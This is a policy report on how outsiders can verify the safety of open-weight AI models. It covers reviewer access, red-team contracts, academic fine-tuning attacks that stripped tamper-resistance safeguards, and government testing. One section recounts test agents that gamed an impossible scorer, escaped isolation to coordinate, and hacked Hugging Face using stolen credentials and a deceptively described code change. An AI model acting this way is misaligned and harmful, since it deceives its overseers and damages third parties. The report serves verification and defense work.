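METR and OpenAI differ on how many of METR's 17 recommendations OpenAI adopted. According to METR, OpenAI counted nine, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI's model card doesn't resolve the difference because it gives only totals for all the reviewers, with 11 of 22 recommendations adopted, including nine of the 12 urgent ones.

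The difference probably comes from METR's recommendation to set clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches High. OpenAI counts it as implemented, while METR counts it as only partially addressed. A developer that reports how many recommendations it adopted is again assessing its own work, so the reviewer's count is worth publishing too.

### The unpublished threshold

The disagreement over criteria matters more than the count. OpenAI told METR that it decides whether to rate a model High through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" (limits set in advance) for biology and chemistry. It did not share these limits, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

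The Tacit Knowledge test shows why an outsider needs to know which score counts as expert level. OpenAI gives two expert marks for it. One is 63%, the score of a biologist who did better than about 80% of the others. The other is 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Every model in OpenAI's comparison scored between the two, so each passed the lower mark and missed the higher one, and METR could not tell readers which mark counted.

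Reviewers also recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying the test provided a safety signal that the others did not. Dropping it would also have removed the only earlier biology test on which o3 had fallen short of the experts. OpenAI may well have been right to keep it, but outsiders can't judge how much a single test affects the outcome when the limits are secret.

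METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI did ask for one material edit. While discussing the criteria for High, METR had mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper, and it removed the reference because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. That is an ordinary reason, but the edit took out information about the point on which METR was least satisfied.

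### What a review adds

A methodology review can catch a poor plan. If Heron's developer intended to train the model for two days on a small set of biology questions, reviewers could ask for more training and better data. They could also ask for a test the developer had overlooked. Readers would later learn which advice the developer rejected.

The reviewers could not check whether Heron's score of 35 was correct without running the exam on the fine-tuned model or at least reading its answers. They also could not try a different attack to see whether the score rose to 65. A review therefore leaves the developer's central result untested, and the statement that the model passed is still a self-attestation. Outside testers who work with the model directly can check some of what a review cannot, as SecureBio did in part for gpt-oss.

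Some improvements would be easy for a developer to make. It could show reviewers transcripts from the model it plans to release, as well as from a stand-in. METR suggests that developers publish fixed thresholds, or at least share them with outside reviewers, before running the tests. A developer could also limit its control over the reviewers' report to hazardous details and trade secrets, and agree in advance that it cannot block their conclusions.

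### What developers published in 2026

Wallace and colleagues hoped that their method would guide other developers of open-weight models, but a search found no fine-tuning tests published by the developers of three major 2026 releases: Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo. The search may have missed a document, and a developer may have run tests and kept the results private. Even so, outsiders have much less evidence about tampering with these models than with gpt-oss.

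| Model | Released | What the developer published | Developer's fine-tuning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Refusal tests, malicious fine-tuning results, response to reviewers | Published, for the larger model |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Capabilities and license | None found |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Capabilities, refusal rate for malicious cyber requests, plans for outside red-teaming | None found |
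| Ergo | December 2026 | Capabilities, speed and cost | None found |

Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page describes the model's skills in coding, office work and video, and invites further research and deployment. NVIDIA, which publishes its own card for the model, notes that Moonshot's card does not disclose the pretraining datasets. Outsiders therefore can't tell from Moonshot's card whether the company filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data.

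Mistral published more about safety, reporting that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models. Wallace and colleagues criticized this kind of evidence because it describes the model before anyone has tampered with it. Refusal rates can mislead even about an untampered model. Kimi K3 refused 94% of such requests in Mistral's comparison, but British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers and Mistral gave the model different tasks, and a certifier would care more about whether a model attempts such operations than about how it responds to a standard list of prompts.

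Mistral did take one step toward a worst-case test. Three weeks before publishing the weights, it announced that security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Testing such a version can show what the model does when it refuses less, but not what an attacker could add with further training or how easily someone could remove the refusals from the public version.

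Findings from the preview would also apply to a weaker model than the one people downloaded, because Mistral kept training the model after the preview. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the release of the weights to October 29. In the three weeks between the preview and the release, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%, according to Mistral.

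Mistral probably has the means to run a fine-tuning test. It says it trained Mistral Large 4 in the same environment it offers customers for training and customizing models. A more likely obstacle is that a developer gains little by publishing such a test. If the safeguards fail, as they have in nearly every published test, the developer has to explain why it is releasing the model anyway.

*Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) promotes the freedom to customize the model with one's own data, which is the same freedom an attacker needs. Amazon had two outside organizations, METR and Nemesys Insights, review the test results and scoring rules behind *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, its risk report on a closed model. It could ask for the same kind of review of an open-weight model, but it would first have to fine-tune the model as an attacker would and give the reviewers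 the results.

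## What can a hired outside red team add?

An outside red team can go further than a methodology review because it works on the model itself. It could rerun the exam on which Heron scored 35 after being attacked, or try a better attack and perhaps raise the score to 65.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts such work by purpose. In "confirmation", outsiders check the developer's own assessment by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or judging whether the evidence supports its safety conclusion. In "robustness" work, they use their own methods, which can include trying to defeat the safeguards. In "supplementation", they lend the developer skills or staff for its internal testing.

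An outside red team could check Heron's 35 through confirmation, but it would need to do robustness work to find the 65. Supplementation might also produce a better attack, but the experts would be working under the developer's control, so they would be first-party assessors and couldn't issue a certificate.

The Frontier Model Forum describes adversarial testing almost entirely as prompting, such as long conversations that weaken a model's refusals. It also advises developers to give outsiders "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect their model weights. This advice makes much more sense for a company that keeps its weights secret than for one that is about to publish them.

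### What the red team gets to work with

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (prompting the model), gray-box access (limited access to its internals, plus fine-tuning) and white-box access (full access to the model). A certifier would also want to know if outsiders saw only documents.

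| What outsiders get | Claim they could support | Main leak risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's report and transcripts | Neither claim, only that the method was sound | Details of training data and attacks |
| Prompting, including a version trained not to refuse | Weak support for a worst-case capability claim | Misuse of the version that doesn't refuse |
| A fine-tuning interface | Durability against the attacks the interface allows | Harmful training data and successful attack methods |
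| The unreleased weights, with and without refusals | Both claims, up to the stated attack budget | A copy of a model the developer may decide not to release |

METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) belongs in the first row. A leak at this level would expose only documents, though a full description of a successful attack is itself hazardous.

Prompting is much more useful when the developer supplies a version trained not to refuse, because refusals can't hide what the model can do. If this version of Heron scores 65, the worst-case capability claim is false. A score of 35 supports the claim only weakly, since an attacker could train the model further. A dishonest tester could use this version to do real harm, such as a cyberattack, but the developer still hosts it and can log what the testers do.

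A fine-tuning interface lets outsiders upload training examples, and the developer's servers train the model and run the result. The interface has to accept harmful examples, or it would block the attack the team wants to test. One successful attack disproves a durability claim. If every attack fails, the certifier learns only that the safeguards survive the kinds of training the interface offers, not whether they survive pruning or the training-free attacks in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*.

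The developer can also see everything the red team uploads, so it could train the model to withstand those particular examples and then pass a second round of testing. The team could guard against this by holding some attacks back until the weights are final.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organizations, recommends fine-tuning access whenever a model's users will be able to fine-tune it, as they always can with an open-weight model. Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could offer unfiltered fine-tuning today without serious security risk.

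At the deepest level of access, the red team needs two versions of the weights. A durability test has to start from the version due for release, with its safeguards in place. A worst-case test can start from a version that doesn't refuse, so the team doesn't have to remove refusals and has more time to teach the model biology.

Developers of closed models fear that outsiders with this much access could steal the weights. A developer of an open-weight model plans to release them anyway, so an early leak matters mainly if the tests go badly and the developer cancels the release, since nobody could recall the leaked copy. A leak of the version that doesn't refuse, or of any copy the team had trained for harm, would be worse, because the developer never meant to publish those. Charnock and colleagues suggest that testers work on the developer's premises, or through software that keeps the weights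 on the developer's servers. Either would reduce the risk of a leak, but the red team would then depend on the developer's machines.

### Cases before a release

A search found no case in which outsiders fine-tuned an open-weight model before its developer published the weights. The search was not exhaustive, and confidentiality agreements may hide some tests.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss itself, and the search found no sign that the outside partners of Z.AI or Mistral fine-tuned GLM-5.3 or Mistral Large 4. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests the British and American government institutes ran after Moonshot launched the model and before it was due to publish the weights. According to TechInformed, the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run, so their estimate of its overall ability rested on a single benchmark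 and was less certain than their estimates for other models.

The best evidence on how outsiders work inside a developer therefore comes from a different kind of job, an investigation of an incident.

### METR at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covers the two accounts published on August 26, one by OpenAI and one by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

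The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

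Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files. The team could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident, even for its own researchers.

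Three people could not read that much in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for the model, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also let the team process up to ten times as much text per minute and turned off filters that had interfered with the work.

GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for the other 5% or so of the attacking agents. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team did not catch the model lying but was not confident that they would have noticed any lies.

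TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) raises the objection that one company was the subject of the investigation, supplied the main tool and funded its use. It also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticizing the use of flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time".

The credits are probably the least worrying part. They can't pay anyone's salary, and the investigators still published findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI. But how much work the team could do depended on what OpenAI chose to supply. Using a model that had taken part in the attack is more serious, since an investigator may share its subject's blind spots. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers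 would have avoided that problem.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. The team then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. METR concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. A red team could check a developer's fine-tuning results in a similar way, by rerunning attacks picked at random from the developer's log, but it would still depend on the developer to supply that log.

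OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13 and so left out the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded how the behavior had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, and it limited how much of the agents' reasoning the team could quote word for word.

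METR discloses all this, and adds that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. It did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says this influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

A red team testing an open-weight model before release would probably depend on the developer in many of the same ways. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and few outsiders have the computers to retrain a model that large. But the team could grade the model's answers with another company's model. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could also repeat the team's attacks, whereas the Hugging Face transcripts remain with OpenAI. A team that passed off a weak attack as a thorough one might be found out within weeks. That would be too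 late to stop the release, but the risk gives the team a reason to be careful.

### How the contract shapes the findings

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside testers usually work under confidential, ad hoc contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

| Contract problem | Effect on the findings | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Testers answer only the developer's questions | Let testers widen the scope, and list what the test left out |
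| Short deadline | Testers find only obvious weaknesses | Set a minimum testing period |
| Confidentiality | Readers can't see what limited the test | Publish the terms, and give the full report to the company's board or a regulator |
| Publication approval | The developer can soften bad news | Allow factual corrections and redactions, but no control over conclusions |
| Repeat business | Testers avoid upsetting a customer they need | Disclose payments, standardize contracts, and restrict moves between testers and developers |

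Deadlines matter a lot for fine-tuning tests. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside teams had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Heron's testers spent about that long training the model on biology, so a team that did the same in 20 business days would have no time left to prepare the data, repeat the run or try a second approach.

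A longer test can delay the release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, as Mistral did during its three-week preview. The testing period should start when the weights are final. This is easy to enforce with open weights because anyone can compare the published file's fingerprint with the one in the test report.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a successful attack would help people repeat it. METR's Hugging Face report opens with a useful compromise, a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except at the places marked in the text.

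The hardest problem is dependence on repeat business, because a red team that loses one of its few customers may struggle to find another. Brundage and colleagues write that only a few developers take part in outside assessments and that evaluators depend on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, the summary of a February 2026 workshop held by a non-profit, reports that industry demand for independent assurance is still weak.

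Having someone other than the developer pay testers would help, but the Hugging Face investigation suggests it wouldn't be enough. METR charged no fee and still worried about its relationship with developers, because they could stop inviting it. Testers would be more independent if they had a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw.

### AVERI's assurance levels

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. He and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far to trust an audit.

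| Level | Time | Access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Prompting, limited documents | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Gray-box, internal records, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box, all company activities | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
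| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access, including hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels unachievable for now. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

AAL-1 would be too weak for Heron's worst-case capability claim because it leaves out sophisticated methods such as malicious fine-tuning. AAL-2 is more promising. Its auditors rerun a sample of the company's internal tests and should notice if the company reported only the favorable ones. They might find, for example, that Heron's developer tried five attacks and published results for only the weakest. To test the full range of tampering, the red team would need the white-box access of AAL-3, but only to Heron rather than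 the whole company.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at whole companies, partly because an audit of one well-behaved model can distract from a riskier one. But much of what a company-wide audit would monitor, such as changes to filters and settings, matters little for a model that users run on their own computers.

Staff of METR, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company also helped write the proposal, and their employers could gain work or influence if audits became standard. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* lists the AI Underwriting Company among AVERI's funders, along with employees of leading AI companies. None of this makes the proposed levels wrong, but it would take many more audits to show whether AAL-2 finds problems that AAL-1 misses.

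A single scale also hides differences between audits. METR's team at OpenAI saw unredacted transcripts that an AAL-1 auditor might never get, but it had only six days and a narrow list of questions. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by separately rating model access, information about the model and time.

The main limitation of the levels for certifying fine-tuning resistance is that they describe how hard it would be for a developer to mislead its auditors, not how hard the auditors attacked the model. The certificate would also have to state the attack budget, for example that an AAL-2 team spent $50,000 attacking Heron and did not defeat its safeguards.

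## What do academic attacks on published defenses tell us?

Developers who publish a defense against fine-tuning usually release the code and a protected model, so academic researchers can try to break it without an invitation and publish the results. Nobody signs a certificate or keeps an official list, so a defense's reputation depends on what later papers report.

Most of the public evidence on whether safeguards survive fine-tuning comes from this informal system. It mainly covers published techniques, which their inventors demonstrate on small models. There is much less evidence about the models that companies release. TAR, the defense that simulates attacks during training, probably has the best-documented history.

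### How TAR's claim shrank

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) starts from a model whose dangerous knowledge the developer has already tried to suppress. In each round, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, then changes the original so that the same attack would teach it less. The inventors hoped that a model trained against many short attacks would also resist long ones.

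In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied the TAR defense to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They reported that attackers could not remove the safeguard even after thousands of fine-tuning steps. They changed this to hundreds of steps in the 2025 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

Their main test was WMDP, a multiple-choice exam used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores about 25%, and the unprotected Llama model scored 70.5% on the biology part.

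| | August 2024 version | ICLR 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed resistance | Thousands of steps | Hundreds of steps |
| Attacks in the biology test | 28 | 26 |
| Length of attacks | Up to 5,000 steps | 500 steps by default |
| Average biology score after an attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |

Some attacks worked much better than the average. In the 2025 version, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model's score at 30% or below, which is close to guessing. Six raised it above 50%, and the strongest raised it to 68%, almost the score of the unprotected model.

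### Rerunning the inventors' own tests

Between the two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which re-examined TAR and an older defense called RepNoise. RepNoise tries to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into random noise. The paper first appeared publicly in December 2024, four months after TAR's first version.

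The RepNoise paper reported that its protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same protected model, code, data and training settings, but shuffled the order of the training examples, which the original code had kept fixed, and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

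The same thing happened with TAR. The TAR paper reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the published scores fell within the range of their results, but every attack raised the biology score above 60% at least once. The TAR paper reported its results accurately, but its tests included too few runs to show how well the attacks could work.

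Other small changes also made the attacks more reliable, including replacing the inventors' custom training software with a widely used package and changing the training schedule. Even without an attack, the first TAR model's score on the biology exam rose from near 25% to above 45% when the team changed the format of the questions and read its full written answers. The original test had missed much of the knowledge the model still had. The inventors' second model didn't have this weakness, but it had become too cautious about harmless biology questions.

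Both defenses were supposed to remove harmful information. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on data that contained none, and the harmful abilities largely came back. Harmless data could not have restored information that was really gone, so a certificate stating that either defense had removed it would have been wrong, even if the model had passed the exam.

The team also found errors that a reader of the RepNoise paper could hardly have noticed. For example, about three quarters of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. Peer reviewers usually judge a paper without rerunning its experiments, so errors like this tend to go unnoticed until somebody tries to reproduce the result.

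Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the findings on TAR and explained two of them. A software library had overridden their random seeds, so their tests used only data orderings that had also occurred in TAR's training. After they fixed this, results varied from run to run at 1,000 steps but stayed consistent at 500 steps for nearly all their attacks. They also found that hazardous material in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities accounted for the weakness to reformatted questions.

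The informal system worked well here. Within months, outsiders found the problem, the inventors traced the cause, and the published claim became narrower and closer to the evidence. A red team working under a confidentiality agreement might have found the same problem without the public hearing about it.

The reputation TAR still has is simpler than the evidence. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes TAR as resisting hundreds of steps on an 8-billion-parameter model. That is the corrected figure, but the one-line summary omits the six attacks that worked and the model's loss of general ability.

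### Training for longer

An attacker who fails after 500 training steps can keep training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, who ran the tests with defense-specific attacks discussed earlier, examined this simpler approach in *A Few Steps Further* (2026). They reviewed 15 defenses and concluded that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who trains only briefly or changes the weights only slightly. After release, attackers don't have to stay within those limits.

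The team then tested six of the 15 defenses on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with three passes through the same 9,000 harmful examples, measuring harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during training. They did this with three training settings, for 72 runs on protected models and 12 on unprotected ones.

In all 72 protected runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. The average increase was 0.37 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, but the smallest was only 0.02. Comparing protected models with unprotected ones is therefore more informative than counting the runs in which harmfulness rose. On Llama 3.1, under the most aggressive setting, the defenses made practically no difference. The six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model finished at 0.528.

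Some of these attacks made models more harmful with little or no loss of general ability. The harmfulness score of a Llama 2 model defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its score on general tests rose from 45% to 54%. CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse under harmful training, but when it was used on a Zephyr model, harmfulness still rose from 0.03 to 0.52 and general ability fell only from 57% to 50%.

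One combination, Zephyr with a defense called VAA, withstood the attacks and never scored above 0.07 for harmfulness. But the defense had already weakened the model, which scored 43% on the general tests before any attack, about a third below the unprotected Zephyr's 66%.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one random seed, and the experience with TAR suggests that more seeds would have turned up worse results. They used one set of harmful examples, and their ability test had 600 questions, some of which they had also used to choose the defenses' settings. They also point out that their longest attack was limited, so they can't tell whether VAA would protect Zephyr against a longer one.

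*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, also from May 2026, describes attacks that need few resources and no fine-tuning, so an attacker may not need the extra training.

### Why inventors report higher numbers

Casper and colleagues described a gap between the resistance that inventors report and the resistance that outside attackers find, and TAR's history fits that description. Casper's co-authors include people from both sides of the TAR dispute, Dan Hendrycks, who helped write the TAR paper, and Peter Henderson, who helped write the re-evaluation.

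The gap exists partly because inventors test a defense while they are building it. Tamirisa and colleagues added some attacks to their list after those attacks had broken early versions of TAR, then included a short version of one of them in TAR's training. After that, the longer version raised the biology score to about 30% instead of 59%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 45% to 35%.

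This is sensible engineering, but it weakens the test, because the inventors have already dealt with some of the attacks on their list. The remaining danger comes from attacks they haven't thought of, which they are badly placed to find. Even an honest developer has the same problem when it tests its own safeguard before release.

Inventors also have less reason to keep attacking their defense once it seems to work. Outside attackers have more reason to keep going, because breaking a well-known defense makes a publishable paper. An inventor's figure is therefore better read as the budget at which the inventor stopped finding successful attacks.

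### What an unbroken defense shows

Academic attackers have the great advantage of working without a client. Qi and colleagues asked the inventors of both defenses to check that they had reproduced the methods correctly, and switched to a newer TAR model at its inventors' request. But the inventors could not limit the team's questions or approve its conclusions, as OpenAI could to some extent with METR.

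The re-evaluation team had interests of its own, though. Henderson had earlier proposed a rival defense, which Tamirisa and colleagues used as a comparison. Four of the team's ten members listed an affiliation with Google, which publishes open-weight models, and two had grants from OpenAI. These interests matter less than they would in a confidential audit, because the team published its code and anyone can rerun the attacks.

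A successful attack is convincing no matter who carries it out, but researchers often don't publish unsuccessful ones. If no paper reports breaking a defense, perhaps many good teams tried and failed, or perhaps nobody tried. Outsiders can't tell which, so the lack of a published attack can't count as a pass.

Nobody is obliged to test published defenses, either. Researchers choose targets that are famous, convenient or interesting, and TAR was all three, since it made a bold claim, came with public code, and ran on a small model. A less prominent defense may never be tested. Even *A Few Steps Further*, a paper about the weaknesses of 15 defenses, tested only six.

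The system also works best when there is a claim to attack. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* notes that Meta generally doesn't publish numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. Researchers often experiment on these models, but they usually have no figure from Meta to confirm or refute.

Academic attacks are also limited by model size. Qi and colleagues could attack an 8-billion-parameter model with four high-end chips, but Kimi K3 is 350 times larger. *TamperBench* concentrates on small models too, so academic evidence is scarcest for the models that would most need a certificate.

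Timing matters less when researchers attack a published technique than when they attack a company's model. Four months was quick enough to correct the claims about TAR, and an academic attack can come before any company relies on the technique. But when a company develops its own safeguard, as OpenAI did when it cut back the biology data for gpt-oss, outsiders normally can't start testing it until the weights are public. Four months is then far too slow, and even Mistral's preview gave its chosen testers only three weeks. Researchers may also want legal protection before they attack a commercial product.

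Even so, a certifier could use the academic record to reject a safeguard that published attacks have broken, unless the developer shows what has changed since. It could also add every relevant published attack to its own tests, so that it wouldn't have to invent them all. If Heron's developer protected the model with an improved version of TAR, the certifier would start with the attacks that beat the original and then look for new ones.

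To make unbroken defenses more informative, researchers would have to report failed attacks. A public register could record who attacked a defense, with what budget, for how long, and whether the attack worked. If ten separate teams made serious attacks and failed, that would be real evidence that the defense holds, though only against attacks with similar budgets and durations.

### How ciphers earn trust

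Cryptographers have long relied on a similar system. In 1997 NIST began a search for a new standard cipher. In 1998 it announced 15 candidates and invited anyone to attack them. In 2000 it chose the design that became AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard.

Cryptographers knew the candidate ciphers' full designs. Many of the world's best cryptographers took part, and they published partial attacks, for example on weakened versions of a cipher, which showed how much security margin remained. They did all this before anyone had to depend on the winner. The lack of a successful attack under these conditions was evidence of security.

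A standards agency could run a similar contest for safeguards. Inventors would submit defenses on a fixed set of open-weight models, and attackers would have a year or two to break them, perhaps for prize money. Testing would then follow a list of targets and a deadline instead of depending on which defenses happen to interest academics, and the record would include defenses that survived.

The contest would still prove less than the one for AES, because a cipher works the same way in every product, whereas a safeguard's protection depends on the model. VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness close to zero throughout the attack, but under the most aggressive setting, Llama 3.1's harmfulness with VAA ended within 0.013 of its level with no defense. A laboratory checking a product that uses AES mainly has to confirm that the product implements the cipher correctly, but a certifier of open-weight models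 would have to attack each new model, even if its safeguard had won the contest.

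## Could government AI institutes certify a release?

A government can provide the money, computing power and skilled staff it takes to attack every new model, without needing a fee or a publishable result. The UK and US governments already run institutes that test advanced AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency that held the AES contest. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Commerce Department reorganized it and made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government (NIST, 2025).

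### What the institutes have to work with

AISI is a research organization inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It lists £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. In February 2024 it had two dozen researchers. AISI may be one of the few outside organizations that could retrain a model as large as Kimi K3.

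Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If that comparison uses the £66 million figure, CAISI has a little over £11 million a year. That would buy about a dozen audits at AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues price at $1 million or more, and leave nothing for other work.

Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model. AISI relies on companies' cooperation, and CAISI on agreements with them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new CAISI agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. It did not list Moonshot, Mistral or Amazon, whose 2026 open-weight models came out without a published fine-tuning test.

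The institutes' most unusual asset is secret information. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that state-backed testers can use national security information that others lack, and that detailed work on how an attack might unfold often requires it. This information could improve the estimate of the attack budget, the least certain entry on a certificate. A private certifier has to guess whether a terrorist group could spend $50,000 on computing and find someone who can fine-tune a model. An institute with access to intelligence reports might know, though it could publish only the budget and not the reasons for it.

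### Why AISI does not call models safe

UK AISI has said that it doesn't act as a certifier. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes it as "not a regulator" and says that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" AISI gives developers feedback but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate, and it takes no responsibility for their release decisions. *Early lessons*, from AISI's first year or so, adds that the science is too young for independent tests to work as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe.

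Parliament could make AISI a regulator, but the science would still be immature. That is less of an objection to a narrow certificate. "Heron's biology safeguards withstood $50,000 of the following attacks" is a much weaker claim than "Heron is safe", and AISI could check the narrower claim with its existing methods, which it says include fine-tuning. It would still have to vouch for the quality of its attacks, and it wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out nearly everything a motivated attacker could.

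AISI's secrecy would also make certification harder. It keeps details of its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare for the tests, and it planned to publish only some of its results. A certificate that hid the attack budget would be useless to readers. AISI could publish the budget, the types of attack and the harms covered, but withhold the test questions and training data. This would protect the test about as well as publishing a syllabus but not the questions protects an exam.

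Then there is time. *Early lessons* describes three tiers of testing:

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to bring out abilities, new attacks, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes experiments with human users | Several weeks |

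AISI moves to a more intensive tier of testing when results from a lower tier are worrying. A serious fine-tuning attack belongs in the top tier, since Heron's testers needed a month for biology alone. But AISI said in 2024 that it couldn't test every released model and chose models by estimated risk, based partly on the computing used in training and how accessible the model would be. Open-weight models should rank near the top on accessibility.

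### GLM-5.2

A government institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, as CAISI did with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Z.ai published the model's weights on June 16, 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not watch or limit the tests. CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It finished the assessment on July 8, about three weeks after the release.

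CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that it was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability or safeguards, so CAISI's results added new information.

CAISI tested the safeguards with 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. But it never refused any of 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI graded those answers for willingness and detail, not correctness.

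The American models had their developers' filters switched on for these tests, and GLM-5.2 had none. Testing GLM-5.2 without filters matches what people get when they download it, though the comparison may look unfair to Z.ai.

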